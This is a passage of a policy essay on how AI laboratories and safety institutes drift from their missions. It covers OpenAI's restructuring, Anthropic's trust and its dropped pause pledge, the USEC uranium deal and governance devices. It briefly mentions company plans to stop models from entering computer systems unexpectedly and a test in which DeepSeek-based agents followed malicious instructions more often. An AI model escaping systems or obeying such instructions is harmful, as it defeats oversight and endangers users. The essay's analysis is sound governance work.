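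For two months, few of the promises had dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies agreed on a timetable on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

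These dates are an improvement because outsiders can check whether the companies meet them. But the announced timetable meets only one of the four requirements of Rosenbacke and colleagues, which is to give a date. It doesn't name the people responsible, set a number that a company must report, or describe a way of stopping that anyone has tested.

The companies will hire their own auditors, so each auditor will have a reason to keep its client happy. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would gain from stricter standards, but the question is reasonable. Paying all auditors from a pooled fund would make them less dependent on any one company.

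Only companies signed the accord, so it places no duties on government laboratories. The government could apply the same rules to its own laboratories without waiting for Congress. It could also go further than it has with the companies, because it already has the legal power to stop work at laboratories it owns. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault at one of the six companies in 2027 will be able to report it, but nothing announced by early December would let that auditor halt a training run.

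## How laboratories drift from their mission

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an institution's actual work away from the purpose its founders gave it, even if the written purpose stays the same. A laboratory can drift through hundreds of small decisions about customers, hiring and budgets, none of which looks serious enough for anyone to stop.

### Revenue, politics and survival

A laboratory that needs customers tends to do more of the work that customers pay for. Equity-run laboratories are the most exposed to this drift, because their managers and investors share the profits. A public laboratory that sold access to its models would have a milder version of this problem, since the ministries funding it would come to rely on the income.

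A laboratory staffed by public employees is more likely to drift towards the priorities of the government of the day, because a minister can instruct its staff directly. The government can redirect an outside operator only by setting new goals under the contract, and a company only through a law, a purchase or enough votes.

An institution can also start choosing work because it will keep the institution open. Outside operators have a strong reason to do this, since the officials who judge their work also decide whether to renew their contracts. An operator that came to think the laboratory was no longer needed would be slow to tell those officials. Public bodies facing budget cuts and companies short of cash have similar reasons.

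A change of purpose can be justified. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded an American charity, now called the March of Dimes, to fight polio. By 1958 a vaccine it had helped fund was ending the disease in the United States, and the charity turned to birth defects. This change was justified because the charity had nearly solved the original problem, it announced the new purpose openly, and donors who disliked the change could stop giving. The change also kept staff and fundraisers in work, so it could look like the charity was putting its own survival ahead of its mission.

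We can ask similar questions about an AI laboratory. Has the original problem gone away, or has new evidence shown that the old approach was wrong? Did the laboratory announce and explain the change beforehand? Did the people who stood to gain from the change make the decision alone? We can also check how the laboratory uses its computing time. Suppose a laboratory founded for open research gives 10% of its computing hours to commercial partners in its first year and 45% in its fourth. It has drifted from its mission if nobody has amended its charter or publicly defended the change.

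### The company that bought Russian weapons uranium

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons over 20 years. Russia would dilute it into reactor fuel for American power stations. The deal would put the material out of reach of thieves and hostile states, and Russia expected to earn about $12 billion.

Congress had just created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company, to take over the Energy Department's business of enriching uranium for power stations. The government also made USEC its agent for the Russian purchase. According to the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, the department had run enrichment mainly to secure domestic supply and prevent proliferation, without a strong profit motive. But the government planned to sell USEC to private investors.

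The conflict began before the sale. The value of reactor fuel comes from both the natural uranium and the work of enriching it. USEC paid Russia for the enrichment, but from 1997 Russia had to find its own buyers for the natural uranium. Meanwhile, the Energy Department gave USEC about 73 million pounds of uranium, which made the company more attractive to investors but also put it in competition with Russia for uranium buyers.

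In the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, Thomas Neff, the physicist who first proposed the Russian purchase, says he warned national security officials in May 1998 that USEC's stockpile could wreck the deal. By his account, Treasury and White House officials who wanted to sell USEC blocked any action. On 26 June Senator Pete Domenici, who had co-written the law authorising USEC's sale, sent the national security adviser a similar warning. The Treasury filed the prospectus three days later, and USEC became a private company on 28 July. Neff was defending his own idea, but later events support much of his account.

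The sale of USEC brought the Treasury about $1.9 billion. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reports that USEC's revenue from natural uranium rose from $25.9 million in fiscal year 1997 to $101.6 million in 2000, although the price was falling. Unable to sell its own uranium at an acceptable price, Russia halted deliveries from late 1998 into early 1999. To restart them, the US government paid Russia $325 million for uranium from earlier shipments.

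In 1999 the market price of enrichment fell below the fixed price that USEC paid Russia. USEC still made money on the Russian fuel because most of its customers had signed long contracts at higher prices, but it made less than it had expected at the time of the sale. It considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million over two years. The energy secretary replied that USEC's figures did not justify the request and that the company might not need any money. The government paid nothing, and USEC stayed because it calculated that leaving would cost more than staying.

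According to GAO's figures, USEC paid Russia an average of about $87 for each unit of enrichment in 2000, when the market price was about 10% lower. On 5.5 million units a year, a rough estimate of the duty's cost to shareholders is almost $50 million. USEC also gained from the arrangement, since it controlled a large share of the fuel entering the American market.

The government had tried to protect the public interest by having USEC promise the Treasury that it would not close either of its two enrichment plants before 2005. But the promise lapsed if the company's credit rating fell below investment grade, which was when the company would most want to close a plant. The rating fell below that level in February 2000, and in June USEC announced that it would close the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

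The regulator could not do much either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was supposed to withhold USEC's operating certificate if granting it would harm a reliable domestic supply. It decided that withholding the certificate would also harm the supply, so it took no action. A committee of government departments had orders to plan how to replace USEC as agent, but it had no plan when USEC threatened to resign. It still had none a year later, and officials could not produce minutes of its meetings.

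American officials nevertheless told GAO that USEC had performed satisfactorily as agent, because it accepted the Russian shipments and paid for them on time. The programme ended in 2013 after removing all 500 tons, and for two decades it fuelled roughly 10% of US electricity generation, according to the Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History*. USEC was less successful in its duty to maintain a domestic enrichment industry. Its last large plant stopped enriching uranium in 2013, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection the next year.

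Only the duty that officials could measure in tons and dollars survived. An AI laboratory's charter could include duties that are similarly easy to check, such as giving government testers every model 30 days before release. A duty to benefit humanity is much harder to check, so a profitable laboratory could neglect it for years without clearly violating it.

The Nation's *Insider Enrichment* also alleged that USEC's officials and advisers had made millions of dollars from insider dealing in the sale. Auditors later criticised the sale of QinetiQ, the British defence laboratory, partly because its managers had gained so much. When the people preparing a sale expect to profit from it, they have little reason to write strict duties into the terms.

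### What OpenAI's foundation kept

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and the non-profit kept control. The change looks justified because the founders' reason for it, that donations could not pay for enough computing power, was connected to the mission.

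In December 2024 OpenAI proposed the more drastic step of turning its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would give up control of the business and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Those causes are worthwhile, but they have little to do with making AGI safe, and the danger OpenAI was founded to address remained.

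The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan. Former employees, charities and other campaigners objected to it. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group.

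Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had opposed the original plan, compares the old structure with the new one:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The non-profit controlled management | The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | In decisions about safety and security |
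| Halting a release | The non-profit could do it | The foundation's safety committee can do it |
| AGI | Reserved for the non-profit to govern | No special right |
| The non-profit's share of the money | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the cap | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant; no cap |

The safety committee has the strongest of these powers. It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

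Most of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. At the start the committee's chair was the only exception, and the agreement required only one more exception within a year. The same people therefore have to appoint, supervise and if necessary dismiss themselves. They must take yearly training on their separate duties, but few directors would vote against a plan on one board after approving it on the other.

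Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation holds 26% of the votes, so removing a director against its wishes would take about 90% of the remaining votes. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that a special class of share lets the foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its whole 26%. But it would then lack the ordinary votes to protect the directors it had appointed.

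The foundation's warrant gives it more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of almost 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the foundation favour speed when caution would be better for the public. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the non-profit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 contradicts that claim, but most of the directors who removed him left when he returned, so the episode still supports Weissman's pessimism.

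OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 it postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). A company seeking only revenue would have had good reason to list. But Altman announced the delay, and his announcement doesn't show that the foundation used any of its powers.

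### Who could take OpenAI to court

The restructuring turned out better than the first proposal mainly because two public officials had the legal power to challenge it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission, hand over control or weaken its own special shares. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. But the attorney general has to decide to sue, and he is an elected politician in a state where OpenAI is a large employer.

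Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own profit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

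Musk also owned a competing AI company, so he was not a neutral guardian of the mission. But any donor would have trouble with these limits. Drift is gradual, so a donor who sues after the first small step can show little harm, and one who waits until the harm is obvious may be too late to sue. A founding law for a public laboratory could avoid this by restarting the time limit for lawsuits with each annual report on the mission.

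### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and both governments renamed them in 2025. Neither institute had a founding statute, so a minister could change its purpose with an announcement. A bill to establish the American institute in law had failed in the previous Congress.

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said security had been the institute's focus from the start.

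Most of the institute's earlier work continued. It kept testing the companies' models for dangerous skills and studying how well their safeguards held up and how AI persuades people. It even expanded its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, although this work has the weakest connection to the new name. The change therefore seems to have removed a minor part of the mission and kept the main work. It was still a loss for the people who worry most about discrimination by AI, and nobody could have sued on their behalf.

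The American change went further. In March 2025 the standards agency that housed the institute removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it asked of its research partners, and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting what the administration saw as burdensome foreign rules for American companies.

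The government repurposed the institute in less than two years, but *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) goes too far in saying the institute was also "dismantled." CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, continued to test for cyber and biological risks, and worked with its British counterpart to find flaws in both companies' safeguards.

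CAISI's September 2025 study of DeepSeek shows how hard it can be to identify drift. The institute reported that agents built on the Chinese company's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. A safety institute should run this kind of test, and the result may well be right, but it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. Outsiders can repeat a published test to check its result for bias, but they have much more trouble learning which tests the institute decided not to run.

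### Anthropic's trust and who can override it

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, and it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from investors. The trust has five members, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. As time passed and Anthropic raised more money, the trust gained the right to appoint and remove more directors, and eventually a majority. The trust also receives notice of actions that could significantly change the company, according to the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety.

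Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. This trust's aim is the long-term benefit of humanity, but members of the public can't sue. The parties who can enforce the trust are those whose interests it exists to restrain. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in 2023, its lawyers explained that the company could enforce the trust, as could shareholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough.

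Anthropic expected the trustees and either the board or the shareholders to agree on most changes to the trust. But a "failsafe" lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew as the trust gained power. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, two law professors writing for Bloomberg Government, think the failsafe is for extreme circumstances, not ordinary business strategy. That reading was reasonable in April 2026, but it depends on shareholders choosing not to use the failsafe more widely.

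Anthropic's stock market listing concentrated those votes. Founder LLC, which initially consists of the seven co-founders, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters. A majority of the seven decides how to vote that share, so four people can direct more than half the votes (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Anthropic has five classes of share, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

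Suppose that overriding the trust takes 75% of the votes and that the founders' share counts toward that total. Outside shareholders could never override it alone, because they hold only 49.9%. The founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of everyone else's votes. The trust is therefore well protected against investors who want higher profits, but less so against founders who change their minds. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. The trustees could do so on board appointments, but only as long as the founders and enough other shareholders leave their powers alone.

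### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document that sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The revision removed a promise not to train models above certain levels of ability without proven safeguards. Wallsten reports that Anthropic will now delay development only if it leads the field and judges the risk of a catastrophe to be significant.

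Those two conditions rule out many of the cases that the old pledge covered. If Anthropic and two other companies were equally likely to be ahead when a dangerous ability appeared, Anthropic would meet the first condition only about one time in three. Because the company judges both conditions itself, outsiders would struggle to show that it should have paused.

Anthropic said that competition had made the old commitment untenable. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one careful company might only let less careful rivals overtake it. Anthropic also announced the change openly, which many drifting institutions don't do. But the original danger had grown, and the people who approved the change worked for or governed the company that would benefit from it. Like USEC's promise to keep its plants open, Anthropic's promise to pause lapsed under the pressure it was meant to withstand.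 Such a promise matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is least inclined to pause.

The trust couldn't prevent this by enforcing the policy, because the earlier version let Anthropic's board amend it after consulting the trust. The trustees' real power was over who sat on the board. Outsiders had no more say over the policy than the trustees did. A California law now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

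### Who can amend, and who can sue

Every device for protecting a mission depends on who can change it and who can go to court if managers ignore it.

| Device | Who can change it | Who can sue to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in a public benefit corporation's charter (Delaware) | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter demands more | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
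| Charitable purpose, as at the OpenAI Foundation | The charity's board, under the attorney general's supervision | Mainly the attorney general |
| Asset lock (British community interest company) | Parliament | The regulator, on the company's behalf |
| Purpose trust, as at Anthropic | Trustees together with the board or shareholders, or a large majority of shareholders alone | The company and some long-term shareholders |
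| Supermajority rule | Usually the same supermajority | Shareholders whose votes the company ignored |
| Sunset review | The legislature | Usually nobody |
| Fixed funding term | The funder when the term ends, or the legislature earlier | The laboratory, if it has a binding contract |
| Published safety policy | The company | Usually nobody, unless a law requires the policy |

A strongly worded commitment can still be weak if a laboratory can drop it quietly or leaves it out of its binding legal documents. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute reports that a year later xAI was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation. OpenAI promises in its published charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead, but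 that promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally binds the company.

An asset lock protects an organization's assets better than it protects its work. A British community interest company can't hand its assets to its owners, and if it transfers them elsewhere, it must get full market value or give them to another body with a similar lock. This would stop the managers of an AI laboratory from selling it cheaply to themselves, but not from spending the whole budget on a profitable chatbot, and it would not stop the researchers from taking what they know to a competitor.

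Supermajority rules slow every change, including good ones. If seven countries must all agree before a laboratory can change its purpose, one of them can keep it working on a problem that no longer matters. Requiring five of the seven to agree in two votes held a year apart would still stop a single new government from redirecting the laboratory.

Under a sunset review, an institution closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Texas has applied this rule to most of its state agencies since 1977, usually every 12 years. Sunset review is the only device in the table aimed mainly at drift towards survival, because it makes managers show that the institution is still worth having. But managers who expect a vote soon also have a reason to please the legislators who will decide on renewal.

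Fixed funding terms protect against those politicians for a while. Wallsten would go further by giving an AI policy institute an irrevocable endowment, so that its funders could never influence its research. The institute would have about 14 scholars and cost $12 million a year, which a $300 million endowment could cover by paying out 4% annually. A laboratory that spent as much on computing as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 would need an endowment of about $1 trillion. A frontier laboratory will therefore always depend on someone who can refuse it more money, and its charter can only determine who that is and how often they decide.

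### Open science and start-ups in the European initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory that seven states plan to own through a consortium, has two aims that may conflict. Its founders promise open science but also hope that the laboratory's results will lead to new companies. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train models could publish it at once or keep it secret until she has raised money for a start-up, and either choice would serve one of these aims. Unless the founders say which aim comes first, nobody will be able to show that the laboratory has drifted from its mission.

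Even as a non-profit, EFAI could license its best results cheaply to companies founded by its own researchers. An asset lock would require a fair price, but that is hard to set for an invention nobody has used yet. The laboratory could also take a small stake in each start-up. If it licensed an invention for €1 million and the start-up later became worth €500 million, a 5% stake would bring in another €25 million. A separate fund should hold the stakes so that the prospect of such gains does not influence which research the laboratory chooses.

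Until the states agree on voting rules, it is unclear who could later change the balance between openness and support for start-ups. If a simple majority could change it, that majority might give in when the private partners' five-year pledge runs out and they ask for earlier access to results in return for renewing it. The laboratory would then be drifting towards revenue to survive. A university that had planned its work around open models probably could not sue unless the founding documents or a contract gave it that right.

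The founders could reduce these risks before the laboratory opens in 2027. They could make publication the default, allow a delay of at most 12 months for a start-up, and require a public reason for any longer secrecy on safety grounds. The laboratory could report each year how many results it had held back and how much computing time it had spent on work with commercial partners. The founders could also let universities take breaches to an independent arbitrator. Later governments might still weaken these rules, but they could not take back models already published under a permanent open licence.
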